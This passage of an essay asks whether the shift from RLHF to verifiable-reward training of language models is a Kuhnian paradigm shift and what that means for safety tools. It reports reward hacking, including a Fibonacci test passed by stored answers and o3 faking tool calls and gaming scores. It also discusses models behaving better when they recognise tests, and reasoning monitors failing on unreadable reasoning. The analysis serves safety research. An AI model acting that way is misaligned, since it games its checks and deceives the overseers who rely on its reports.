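# When is a change in machine-learning training a paradigm shift? Kuhnian and engineering criteria, and what they predict for AI alignment

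## What does "paradigm shift" mean, and which changes in AI training is it applied to?

A paradigm shift is a change in the basic theories, methods and standards by which a research community works. The phrase comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who used it in 1962 to describe upheavals in physics, astronomy and chemistry. People now also use it for changes in how engineers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A prominent recent candidate is the move from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLHF trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, while RLVR trains it on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code with tests.

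Two widely read writers on the field judged the importance of that move very differently in early 2025. Nathan Lambert, who had helped name RLVR, introduced a recorded talk, Interconnects' *An unexpected RL Renaissance*, by calling the new style of training "a far bigger deal than the emergence of RLHF". The talk's opening chapter is titled "The ingredients of an RL paradigm shift". Sebastian Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, started from RLHF, described the new methods as "more or less related" to it, and explained RLVR as the same procedure with one expensive part removed.

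Lambert and Raschka disagree less than this suggests. In his textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert grants that RLVR "proceeds very similarly to RLHF" and calls the change "more a reallocation of the stages of training" than a new invention. Raschka took the muted reception of GPT-4.5 and Llama 4, two large models without the new training, as a hint that size and data alone were reaching their limits. So they agree about the method and, roughly, about the results. They leave open whether a modest change in method with large results counts as a paradigm shift, which depends on how the term is defined.

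### Kuhn's account

Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes most research as "normal science", in which researchers take the foundations of their field for granted and work on puzzles that those foundations supply. Like someone doing a crossword, they expect that a solution exists and that finding it depends mainly on their own skill. Kuhn called results that don't fit anomalies. Scientists ignore them or explain them away for as long as they can, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*. An anomaly becomes serious when it interferes with everyday work, for example by casting doubt on an instrument that much of the field relies on. A crisis is a widespread loss of confidence in those foundations. If the community then adopts a rival set, that is a revolution, and normal science resumes on the new foundations.

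After a revolution in this sense, the new paradigm usually fails to explain a few things that the old one explained, which philosophers call Kuhn-loss. Supporters of the two paradigms may also lack a common measure for deciding which is better, because their terms, observations or standards of success differ. Kuhn called this incommensurability.

Kuhn was less clear about what exactly shifts. Margaret Masterman's *The Nature of a Paradigm* (1970) opens with the difficulty of his "multiple definitions". According to Kindi, in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, Masterman counted twenty-one senses of the word; Kuhn, in his reply, put the number at twenty-two. Masterman, a sympathetic critic, argued that a paradigm is fundamentally an artefact that researchers can use to solve puzzles, even where no theory exists yet. This reading suits machine learning rather well, since engineers there often have a recipe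 that works before anyone can explain it.

Kuhn answered in a postscript dated 1969 that most of the variation was inconsistency of style, but that two distinct uses remained. In the broad sense, a paradigm is "the entire constellation of beliefs, values, techniques, and so on" that a community shares, which Kuhn proposed to rename a "disciplinary matrix". In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a concrete solved problem that members of the community use as a pattern for solving others. Kuhn thought the narrow sense was the deeper one and illustrated it with an example from mechanics. Galileo found that a ball rolling down a slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on a second slope, and he came to see the ball as a kind of pendulum. Christiaan Huygens then treated a real, solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's idealised ones. Daniel Bernoulli later found the speed of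 water flowing out of a tank by treating the water as similar to Huygens's pendulum. All three relied on the law "Actual descent equals potential ascent", but a beginner would have learned next to nothing from the law alone, without the skill of seeing a new problem as a version of an old one.

In the teaching guide *Thomas Kuhn, The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Wray distinguishes a further sense of "paradigm," in which it means a theory, such as Newton's physics. This sense hardly applies to RLHF or RLVR, because neither is a theory.

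The postscript also loosened Kuhn's scheme in ways that matter for something as small as a training recipe. A revolution can take place inside a community of fewer than twenty-five people and go unnoticed outside it. A crisis usually comes first, but it doesn't have to. Kuhn also wrote that new instruments, such as the electron microscope, may be developed in one specialty and cause a crisis in another when researchers there adopt them. AI alignment seems exposed to this kind of crisis. The engineers who develop training methods and the researchers who try to make the resulting models safe overlap, but they work on different problems, and a change that the engineers see as steady progress could make the safety researchers' tools unusable. Kuhn held that a paradigm governs a group of practitioners before it governs a subject, so we can't say whether "AI" has had a paradigm shift without specifying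 which group's paradigm we mean.

Hardly anyone in the fields that study science now accepts Kuhn's model as correct in detail, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009). The same entry lists the historian I. B. Cohen's four tests for a revolution: the participants and their contemporaries must see it as one, documentary histories must count it as one, later historians and philosophers must agree, and so must later scientists in the field. Copernicus's work fails, since few people paid attention to it for half a century. Lambert's talk is some evidence of how contemporaries see the changes in AI training, but the other tests take decades, too long to warn anyone about next year's models.

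### The looser use in AI writing

Writers on AI seldom use the word this strictly. In everyday use, a "new paradigm" may be any technique that makes a visible difference, and a chapter title like Lambert's comes with no definition. More careful authors stretch the term too. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, cites Kuhn, gives exemplars a central place, and divides some sixty years of AI into four paradigms: expert systems, machine learning, deep learning and "general intelligence", the era of large pretrained models such as GPT-3. Dhar argues that each paradigm overcame a limitation that had stopped the one before. Expert systems needed specialists to spell out their knowledge as rules, which could take years. Machine learning drew the rules from data, but people still had to prepare the data by hand, until deep learning made it possible to use raw images and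 text.

This is a reasonable history, but it differs from Kuhn's in two respects. First, Dhar's exemplars are whole families of technique ("rules", "deep neural networks"), whereas Kuhn meant a single solved problem that students learn to imitate. Second, Dhar's summary of the four eras puts a plus sign before each new capability to show that it adds to the previous ones. Kuhn wrote his book against this cumulative picture, in which each era keeps everything the last one had.

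The choice of scale also determines whether a change counts as a paradigm shift. Dhar's fourth paradigm includes everything since GPT-3, so the step from RLHF to RLVR is not a shift under that scheme. The same step might count as several shifts on Kuhn's scale, where a paradigm can belong to a community of twenty-five people.

### The stages of training

A language model goes through several kinds of training, and the dispute concerns the later ones.

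Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large collection of text. The review article *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) puts the collection at 1 to 20 trillion tokens. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The resulting model can continue any text but has no particular tendency to answer a question helpfully.

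Supervised fine-tuning follows. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and engineers train the model to imitate them.

In RLHF, the model writes several answers to the same prompt (four, in Raschka's walk-through) and people rank them. Engineers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer changed to output a single number. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. According to Krishnamurthy, this takes 100 million to 10 billion tokens, a small fraction of what pretraining takes.

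The label "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) can cover a training stage that uses neither reinforcement learning nor human feedback. *Tulu 3* (2024), the openly documented recipe that introduced the name RLVR, has a preference stage like this. It used another language model, GPT-4o, to score answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. It then applied direct preference optimisation, which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy treats this method as a form of RLHF.

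RLVR replaces the judge with a program. In the cycle Lambert describes, training samples several answers to each of many questions, pushes the model towards the correct ones, and repeats with the same questions, perhaps hundreds or thousands of times. In one of Lambert's examples, the model must find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It can reason in any way, but must put its final answer in a box. A few lines of code extract the number and return 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. In another example, the model must write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. A program tests the function on the inputs 0, 1 and 10, and the reward is 1 if all three tests pass. A function that merely stored the three expected results would earn the same reward. This would be a small case of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

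Models that have had a great deal of this training, called reasoning models, write out their working at length before they answer. By Lambert's account, the training first succeeded with OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. Learning from whether an answer was correct is an old principle. Lambert calls it almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning and lists attempts to apply it to language models from 2022 onwards.

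The most recent stage applies reinforcement learning to long agent tasks, in which the model takes many steps, uses tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and receives a reward for the outcome. In Lambert's table of 2025 models, examples include Kimi K2 (July), which combined synthetic agent data with reinforcement learning, and MiMo-V2-Flash (December), which used "large-scale agentic RL" for reasoning and coding. When a program can check the outcome, this is RLVR with more steps before the reward.

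Engineers sometimes reorder these stages or skip some of them. DeepSeek alternated fine-tuning, RLVR and RLHF to make R1. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training ends with RLVR and uses no RLHF. It explains that every prompt in the training set had a clear-cut check, so a learned reward model would only have added noise. Lambert notes that most reasoning models still go through a lot of RLHF.

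### One objective, two sources of reward

Raschka's side of the argument is easiest to see in the mathematics. Krishnamurthy writes RLHF, RLVR and their relatives as one problem:

maximise over π:  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here x is a prompt and y a complete answer to it. The policy π is the model in training, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer; the dot in π(·|x) stands for all the answers at once. The reward r(x, y) is a number that measures how good the answer is. E[ ] is the average over prompts from the training set and answers generated by the current policy. The reference model π_ref is a frozen earlier version, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),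 which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy favours answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

In RLHF, r comes from the reward model. Engineers usually fit this model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which sets the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b at 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if a scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes RLVR as replacing the reward model with a verification function. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating practice problems, writes the RLVR objective with the same KL term and β, so the formula differs only in r, which is restricted to 0 or 1.

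The problem has a known solution, which helps show what changing r does. The best policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time and a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 1, the best policy solves it about 40% of the time; with β = 0.1, more than 99.9%. Now suppose a reward model replaces the checker and overrates a flattering answer by 0.5. At β = 0.1, this error raises that answer's probability by a factor of about 150 relative to an equally good one. This is a simple example of over-optimisation, in which optimising a measured reward too strongly harms the goal it was meant to represent.

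This explains much of the appeal of checkers. The DeepSeek team avoided neural reward models when training R1-Zero because they found them vulnerable to reward hacking at large scale, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook, advises making tasks verifiable wherever possible. Krishnamurthy goes further and says that RLVR pushes models towards "genuine procedural understanding". The Fibonacci tests give some reason to doubt this, since a checker is exact about what it tests but doesn't measure anything else.

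The main difficulty in training can change even when the formula stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey written for statisticians, argues that this happened between RLHF and RLVR. In RLHF, the difficulty is estimating the true reward from people's choices, which are noisy because people disagree and make mistakes. In RLVR, the reward is nearly free of noise, and the difficulty is search, because training can only reinforce a correct answer that the model happens to write, and on a hard problem that may almost never happen. The survey concludes that RLVR complements RLHF rather than replacing it, because a program can't check whether a condolence letter is tactful.

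Some developers have also begun to depart from the shared formula. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the KL penalty slows training and may not improve results, and that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models dropped it for rule-based rewards, which amounts to setting β to zero. The penalty had also kept the new model's behavior close to the reference model's. If an earlier stage taught the reference model to refuse dangerous requests, nothing in the objective now preserves those refusals.

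### Alignment methods and the five criteria

Krishnamurthy, like many engineers, uses "alignment" for all training after pretraining, including RLVR. The rest of this report uses the word as safety researchers usually do, so an alignment method is any technique for making a model behave as intended or for finding out whether it does.

Such methods fall into three families. Safety training changes the model, for instance through RLHF in which raters mark down dangerous or dishonest answers. In evaluation, researchers give the model harmful requests, or tasks on which it could cheat, and record what it does. In interpretability, they read the network's internal activity to find out what information the model holds and uses. RLHF is both a safety training method and a stage of ordinary training, so when engineers shift effort from RLHF to RLVR, they also shift it away from an alignment method.

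All of these methods depend on assumptions about how the model was trained. A trained refusal lasts only if later training doesn't undo it. A test result is evidence about real use only if the model behaves similarly in both settings. A tool that detects a concept from the network's internal activity works only while the network stores that concept in the same form. A new kind of training can break one of these assumptions without any outward sign.

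Five criteria for a paradigm shift are in play, two of them from Kuhn and the rest from engineering and the study of technology:

1. Incommensurable problem framings: researchers before and after the change lack a common measure for their work, because their terms, observations or standards of success differ.
2. New exemplars: the community has taken up a different solved problem as the pattern to copy.
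3. A new dominant training signal: the feedback that does most to shape the model now comes from a different source.
4. A break in scaling laws: the fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data or computing power stop holding, and others have to take their place.
5. The failure of existing tools: the change makes the skills and instruments built for the old technology useless for the new one.

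Whether RLVR was a paradigm shift is only a question about words unless the answer has practical consequences, which it might. A safety team whose company is about to train a model on week-long agent tasks has to decide, before the model exists, which of its tests and monitors to rebuild. Knowing that a paradigm shift is under way helps that team only if shifts, by the criterion in use, have tended to coincide with broken tools, and only if the criterion can be applied before the tools break. Neither condition is obviously met. Two groups of researchers could talk past each other for years while every monitor kept working, and a change too routine for anyone to call a revolution, such as setting β to zero, could disable a monitor overnight.

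## Did reasoning training change what counts as the problem?

The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry. The side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure, because no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend applied the word to scientific theories in 1962. Many readers took them to mean that science is irrational, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, critics often counted the pair among "the worst enemies of science". But we can still compare the two lengths. The diagonal is about 1.414 times as long as the side, and we can calculate the ratio as precisely as we like. Kuhn likewise insisted that scientists can compare incommensurable theories, though they have no neutral rule that settles which one is better.

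Engineers routinely compare RLHF with RLVR, so we need to find out whether they judge both by the same standard or the standard changed with the training.

### Three kinds of incommensurability

Kuhn's book conflated three kinds of incommensurability. Semantic incommensurability is a difference in what words mean. The usual example is "mass", which is conserved in Newton's physics but can turn into energy in Einstein's. Newton's equations follow from Einstein's as an approximation for slow-moving objects, but Kuhn denied that this makes Newton's theory a special case of Einstein's, because the "mass" in the derived equations is still Einstein's. *Incommensurability* (Shapere 1998) gives the thesis in its strongest form, that the two concepts of mass are too different to compare at all. Kuhn spent decades correcting that reading. What a word refers to can also change. Followers of Ptolemy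 counted the sun as a planet but not the Earth, and followers of Copernicus did the reverse.

Perceptual incommensurability is a difference in what scientists see. Antoine Lavoisier saw oxygen where Joseph Priestley saw dephlogisticated air, meaning air without phlogiston, a substance that chemists then believed burning materials gave off. Kuhn wrote that the two sides in such a dispute work in different worlds, which remains one of his most controversial claims.

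Methodological incommensurability is a difference over which problems a theory has to solve and what counts as solving them. Followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any theory of motion to explain why pieces of matter attract each other. Many people at first rejected Newton's theory because it didn't. Once physicists had accepted the theory, they stopped treating the question as scientifically legitimate. The question returned to physics only when general relativity offered an answer.

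What happened to that question is an example of Kuhn-loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn thought a new paradigm must keep nearly all of its predecessor's power to solve quantitative problems, though it may lose some qualitative explanations.

According to the philosopher Howard Sankey, Kuhn first used "incommensurability" to cover differences of meaning, observation and method, then restricted it to differences of meaning. This makes the criterion awkward to apply to AI, because the kind of difference that best fits machine learning is one that Kuhn later excluded.

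### Model-types

*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) divides the field into "model-types", families of models that extract patterns from data in different ways, such as neural networks, decision trees, graphical models and support vector machines. Researchers often commit to one model-type, usually after a striking success persuades them that it will do well on many other problems with more work.

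Commitment to a type of model affects which problems its supporters choose. Deep learning was weak at causal and logical reasoning, so its supporters tried to teach neural networks to reason, although other types of model were already better at it. Commitment also narrows the search for solutions. When a network fails, its supporters change its settings or say that it needs more data or computing power, and they seldom abandon it for something else. They also build what their type of model needs. Deep learning needs big datasets, graphics chips and software that calculates derivatives automatically. As companies supplied these, deep learning became easier to use and attracted more people.

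All this resembles work under a Kuhnian paradigm, but Dotan and Milli point out that a model-type isn't a theory. Unlike Newton's laws, a support vector machine makes no claims about the world that could turn out false. Researchers may have hypotheses about which model-type will succeed, but the model-type doesn't consist of them.

Dotan and Milli begin their argument about incommensurability with a graph of two models' accuracy. Model A is more accurate when data is scarce and model B is more accurate when data is plentiful, so the curves cross. Supporters of A and B could agree on every point of both curves and still disagree about which model is better, because one group thinks a typical problem comes with a thousand examples and the other thinks researchers should collect a million. Dotan and Milli argue that deep learning rose partly by changing people's minds about which conditions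 matter. After a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, researchers increasingly judged models in settings with plenty of data and computing power, where deep learning does best. So how people evaluate model-types depends on which type they already favour. It also depends on their political values, since tests that require huge amounts of computing power favour rich companies.

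Only the methodological kind of Kuhn's three kinds of incommensurability applies here. The two groups mean the same thing by "accuracy" and read the same numbers off the graph. They aren't trying to describe what the world is like, so there is little reason to think they see different worlds or speak different languages. Dotan and Milli count this as an advantage, because philosophers have aimed most of their criticism at the semantic kind.

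The remaining disagreement is fairly mild, though, because either side could state the other's position fairly. Dotan and Milli mention a partial remedy, a proposal from the Allen Institute for AI that researchers report accuracy as a function of the amount of computation used. Readers could then see the whole curve, but they would still have to decide which part of it they care about, and I see no formula for making that choice.

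### Preference and correctness

Applied strictly, this scheme implies that reasoning training was not a paradigm shift. RLHF and RLVR both train neural networks, so the model-type did not change.

But engineers can commit to a training recipe in the same way. Those who favour RLVR pick problems with checkable answers, above all mathematics and code. When a task is hard to check, they look for a version that a program can grade. They build graders and secure environments for running code, much as RLHF's supporters hired people to rank answers. They also judge success by whether an answer passes a check, rather than by which answer people prefer, as in RLHF.

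Suppose two models attempt the same hundred mathematics problems. One solves 60 and explains each step clearly, while the other solves 90 but its explanations are a jumble of symbols and half-sentences. Raters who value clear explanations might well prefer the first, but a checker that scores only the final answers will always rank the second higher. As with the crossing curves, people can agree on the facts and still disagree about which model is better.

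Kuhn-loss is harder to find. The best candidate is the problem of inferring what people want from their noisy choices, which doesn't arise during an RLVR stage. But most reasoning models still go through RLHF as well, so developers haven't abandoned the problem. Mellum2 comes closer to a loss because its developers left RLHF out, but they did so because they could check every task in their training set, not because they had concluded that human preferences were no longer worth studying.

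### Did "over-optimisation" change its meaning?

If reasoning training had changed the field's language, the change should show in words that people used both before and after it, such as "over-optimisation". In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, Lambert uses one definition of the word for three eras of reinforcement learning: the optimiser is stronger than the environment or reward function it learns from, so it finds the flaws.

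In the era of control, researchers trained simulated robots and game players. In some of Lambert's early work, a simulated animal that should have learned to run turned cartwheels instead, because cartwheeling maximised its forward speed. In a better-known case, a boat in a racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and never finished the race. Lambert blames brittle simulations and unrealistic tasks.

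In the RLHF era, models that engineers trained too hard repeated random tokens and produced gibberish. Lambert blames this on the reward functions, which didn't match what the engineers wanted.

The example from the RLVR era is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach it to use tools, in addition to earlier training in mathematics and code. The research group Transluce found that o3 described actions it had never taken. Lambert guesses that training had sometimes rewarded fake tool calls as if they were real, so the model learned to repeat them. METR, which measures how long models can work alone, found that o3 could work for longer than any other model but tended to hack its scores. Lambert concludes that this kind of over-optimisation left the model's results as good as before but made it worse at language and at explaining itself.

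When astronomers adopted Copernicus's theory, they stopped counting the sun as a planet and began counting the Earth as one. By this test, "over-optimised" has kept its meaning, because no system has left the class. The cartwheeling animal still belongs there, and Lambert can describe all three eras to the same reader in the same terms.

The o3 example strains the definition, however, because it combines two different faults. The faked tool call is much like the boat in the lagoon, since the model earned a reward through a flaw in the scoring. The strange language needn't involve such a flaw. A check on final answers doesn't score the wording, so the wording can drift even when the check works as intended. Whether this counts as over-optimisation depends on whether the user wanted to understand the answers or only wanted them to be correct. So the word kept its meaning, but people with different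 standards can disagree about whether it applies, which is Dotan and Milli's kind of incommensurability again.

Even that disagreement was limited in this case. Writing in Interconnects, Lambert treats legibility as an important benefit of language models and expects more complex training to restore it. If developers stopped regarding unreadable reasoning as a defect, that would be Kuhn-loss. Lambert also suspects that OpenAI trained o3 with softer rewards alongside RLVR, such as scores from another language model. If so, some of the odd behaviour may come from the older problem of an unreliable judge.

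### The case for continuity

Raschka and Krishnamurthy would say that this argument exaggerates the importance of changing the reward r, the only term that differs between the RLHF and RLVR formulas.

A follower of Kuhn could reply that Newton's equations also follow from Einstein's. Kuhn's point was that a shared formula can hide a change of meaning, and the meaning of r does change somewhat. In RLHF, r estimates how highly people would rate an answer, and the estimate can be wrong. In RLVR, r records whether the answer passed a check, and the record is accurate even if the check is poor. An engineer who doubts the reward therefore needs to collect more human ratings in RLHF, but to examine the checking program in RLVR.

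People move easily between the methods, which is better evidence of continuity. Kuhn compared a change of paradigm to a religious conversion, and nothing like that seems to have happened here. Tulu 3 and R1 each used both preference training and RLVR on a single model. People who were talking past each other would find it hard to divide up the work like this. The difference in r matters to an engineer tracking down a fault, but each side can explain it in a few sentences, and the other can follow without giving up its own way of thinking.

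### How closely to look

The answer also depends on how large a community we consider. Taken as a whole, machine learning has had one paradigm for decades. Dhar dates it to the late 1980s and 1990s, when growing amounts of data let researchers treat accurate prediction as the mark of knowledge. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the field's basic practice the "train-test paradigm". The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the same practice as a simple trick: split the data in two, do anything with the training part, and rank the models on the test part.

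RLVR makes no difference at this grain because the mathematics behind this practice doesn't depend on how engineers trained the model. If researchers test a model on n fresh items, Hoeffding's inequality implies that its measured error will probably lie within a margin of the order of 1/√n of its true error. With 10,000 questions that are simply right or wrong, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The guarantee weakens when researchers reuse a test set and keep whichever model scores best, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems says that benchmarks now face a crisis. If that crisis led researchers to give up ranking models on test data, it would be a better candidate for a paradigm shift at this grain than a new source of reward.

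A closer look gives other answers:

| Community | Standard its members share | Did RLVR change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning as a whole | Performance on data kept out of training | No |
| Deep learning | The same, with plentiful data and computing power | No |
| Developers who train language models after pretraining | Human preference, later joined by automatic checks | Partly |
| Specialists who build one kind of reward | How well a reward model predicts human choices, or how reliably a program grades answers | Yes, for those who switched |

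Scientific revolutions look less like sharp breaks when historians study them closely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In their historical context, the supposed revolutionaries all still belonged partly to older traditions, and John Maynard Keynes called Newton "the last of the magicians". The historian Steven Shapin opened a book on the Scientific Revolution by declaring that there had been no such thing. The move to RLVR also looks less like a sharp break up close, since most of the developers who adopted it kept using RLHF too.

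No grain is correct in itself, but some are more useful for a given purpose. A safety team cares about the standard used by the people who train its own company's models. That is the third row of the table, which unfortunately has the least decisive answer.

### Changes that arrive one at a time

Kuhn's early account suggests that problems, methods and standards change together. If they did, the choice among the five criteria would hardly matter, because a real shift would meet all of them at about the same time.

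The philosopher Larry Laudan rejected this view. *Philosophy of Progress* describes an earlier book of his as mainly an account of how scientists have actually made decisions, relating their goals to their methods. Laudan later argued that aims, methods and theories change piecemeal. Scientists may revise a method while keeping their aims, or drop an aim while keeping their theories, and they can give reasons for each step. They have good reason to abandon an aim if nobody could achieve it or if it conflicts with the values implicit in the community's practice.

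The history of RLVR fits this account better than Kuhn's. Developers changed the source of the reward for some tasks but still aimed to build a useful assistant. Some teams later dropped the KL penalty, for separate reasons. Engineers could also explain the switch to checkers as a way to reduce reward hacking, without appealing to conversion.

Laudan's argument generalises from past cases, and other philosophers dispute the history. Even if every past change had been piecemeal, the next one could still be wholesale. But Laudan does give a reason not to expect the five criteria to agree, so each one needs its own evidence. A field could copy a new exemplar while its standards stayed the same, or find that a scaling law had broken without anyone changing what they were trying to do.

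### What a safety team could learn from it

This criterion is useful to a safety team because a change in what developers measure is often visible in the training plan, before the model exists. The team can list what the old reward covered and the new one leaves out. For example, raters in RLHF could mark an answer down for being dangerous, rude or impossible to follow, but a program that only checks the final number doesn't detect these faults.

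The list shows where to look for trouble, but not whether a tool has stopped working. Refusals, for example, may survive a later training stage that never rewards them. The list can also miss problems. A safety test may keep the same questions and scoring but lose its value because the new model recognises tests and behaves better during them.

A monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions needs that reasoning to be readable by people, but a reward for correct answers alone gives the model no reason to keep it readable. Interconnects quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that reinforcement learning has gone properly when models stop thinking in English. A team that compared the old reward with the new one could have seen that the monitor might fail, but they would have had to train the model and read what it wrote to find out whether the monitor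 still worked.

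## Did the field adopt new model solutions to copy?

Kuhn thought that exemplars, the solved problems that researchers copy, did more than stated rules to hold a field together. He drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that people easily recognise a new game because it resembles games they already know, even though nobody can name a feature that all games and only games share. In "The Priority of Paradigms", a chapter reprinted in LOUIS Pressbooks' *Biography of Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn argues that scientists recognise legitimate research problems in much the same way.

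One of Kuhn's reasons was that historians have great difficulty finding the rules behind a research tradition. Another was that scientists argue about rules mainly when they have lost confidence in their models. He also described a chemist and a physicist who had learned the word "molecule" from different solved problems. When an investigator asked them whether a single atom of helium is a molecule, the chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases, and the physicist said no, because it has no molecular spectrum.

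According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and sets the standard for judging the solutions. For example, when Coulomb proposed his law of electric force, physicists counted its resemblance to Newton's law of gravity in its favour.

### AI's success stories

The computer scientist Nello Cristianini (2014) applied this idea to AI by analysing the contents of the field's longest-running conference series. He argued that researchers pass on their assumptions through the success stories they choose to tell, so when those stories change, the field's goals, methods and expectations change too.

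*Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence* (Cristianini, 2019) describes how the field's model solutions changed. Early researchers modelled intelligence on chess, in which a reasoner examines the possible moves and picks the most promising. They expected to translate languages by first working out how language works. From the late 1990s, the new successes were machine translation and handwriting recognition, followed by spam filters and product recommendations. These systems found statistical patterns in large collections of examples, and nobody had to explain how language or vision worked. Researchers concluded that they should collect examples of the behaviour they wanted.

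Cristianini thinks this lesson led to further shortcuts. Designers began to use data that people had produced for other purposes. For example, they counted clicks instead of asking users whether a search result was relevant. A click is a fair sign of relevance in a search engine, but a recommendation system that maximises clicks may steer its users instead of serving them. Cristianini calls the work of fixing such problems later an "ethical debt". His argument is a reconstruction of history, and someone else might choose different stories, but it describes a field that copied a successful method for years before learning what problems the method would cause.

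### Why AlexNet, and not an earlier winner?

The best-known exemplar in machine learning is AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest for sorting images into 1,000 classes. Nobody entered a deep neural network in 2010 or 2011, when the best error rate was 25.8%. AlexNet, the only deep network in the 2012 contest, had an error rate of 16.4%, about ten points below the runner-up. By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks.

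Dotan and Milli point out, though, that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had already won four computer-vision contests with neural networks between May 2011 and 20 September 2012, ten days before the ImageNet contest. Those wins had far less effect than the ImageNet result.

Dotan and Milli's explanation is mostly about ImageNet's size. The established contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 classes and 19,737 images in 2010, while ImageNet had 1,000 classes and about 1.46 million images. Sceptics had asked why anyone would try to recognise thousands of kinds of object before they could recognise one well. AlexNet's success on that scale persuaded people that its method would work elsewhere. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, recalled thinking that whoever did really well on ImageNet could solve image recognition. The AlexNet paper also predicted that the results would improve simply with faster chips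 and bigger datasets. AlexNet gave researchers something to try next, a way to try it, and a score to beat, which is everything an exemplar does.

The ten-point margin may have mattered as much as the size of the dataset, and we can't separate their effects from a single case. The enthusiasm also went well beyond the evidence. Dotan and Milli quote a 2019 conference paper noting that nobody had systematically tested whether models that did better on ImageNet also did better on other vision tasks.

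*Paradigmatic Revolutions in Computer Vision* accepts that researchers eagerly adopted deep learning but denies that its current methods are fully a paradigm for computer vision. That objection concerns Kuhn's broad sense of "paradigm", and a community can widely copy an exemplar without agreeing on much else.

### InstructGPT and R1-Zero

For language models, the first such pattern was InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in March 2022. It combined supervised fine-tuning with RLHF. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert and Timbers, who had worked together on Ai2's Olmo models, treat it as the first canonical recipe for training after pretraining. Developers then varied it. For Llama 2 (July 2023), Meta repeated the reinforcement learning over several rounds and used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. For Llama 3 (July 2024),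 Meta ran six rounds of post-training but used the reward model only to filter answers.

The next pattern came from DeepSeek, which published R1 on 20 January 2025. R1-Zero, an earlier model in the same project, went from pretraining to reinforcement learning with no fine-tuning in between. Lambert writes in *The Rise of Reasoning Models* that R1-Zero showed that large-scale reinforcement learning alone could make a model write out its reasoning. DeepSeek then used R1-Zero's outputs to help train R1.

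As with AlexNet, most of the components already existed. Tulu 3 had used RLVR two months earlier, and DeepSeek's V3 had combined fine-tuning with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm in December 2024. OpenAI's o1 had come first, but OpenAI did not publish its training method. DeepSeek described a method that others could follow, in which reinforcement learning was central instead of a final refinement. The timing also helped, as Lambert reports that pretrained models only became good enough for this kind of training in about 2024.

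Other teams followed quickly. Open-Reasoner-Zero, with public code, data and weights, appeared on 18 February, 29 days after R1. In April, Alibaba's Qwen 3 used a multi-stage recipe like R1's for its larger models. Moonshot's Kimi 1.5 came out on the same day as R1, so it can't have been a copy.

The copies differ in ways that Kuhn would have expected. Their developers agree on what they are imitating but not on the rules. Open-Reasoner-Zero replaced R1's algorithm with an older one, PPO, and left out the KL penalty. Timbers notes that two 2026 models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, change the randomness of their sampling during training. One team says to start with high randomness and reduce it, and the other says the opposite.

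### The update rule behind R1

R1's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is simple enough to work through by hand. For each problem the model writes a group of G answers, and a checker gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. GRPO then works out an "advantage" for each answer, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

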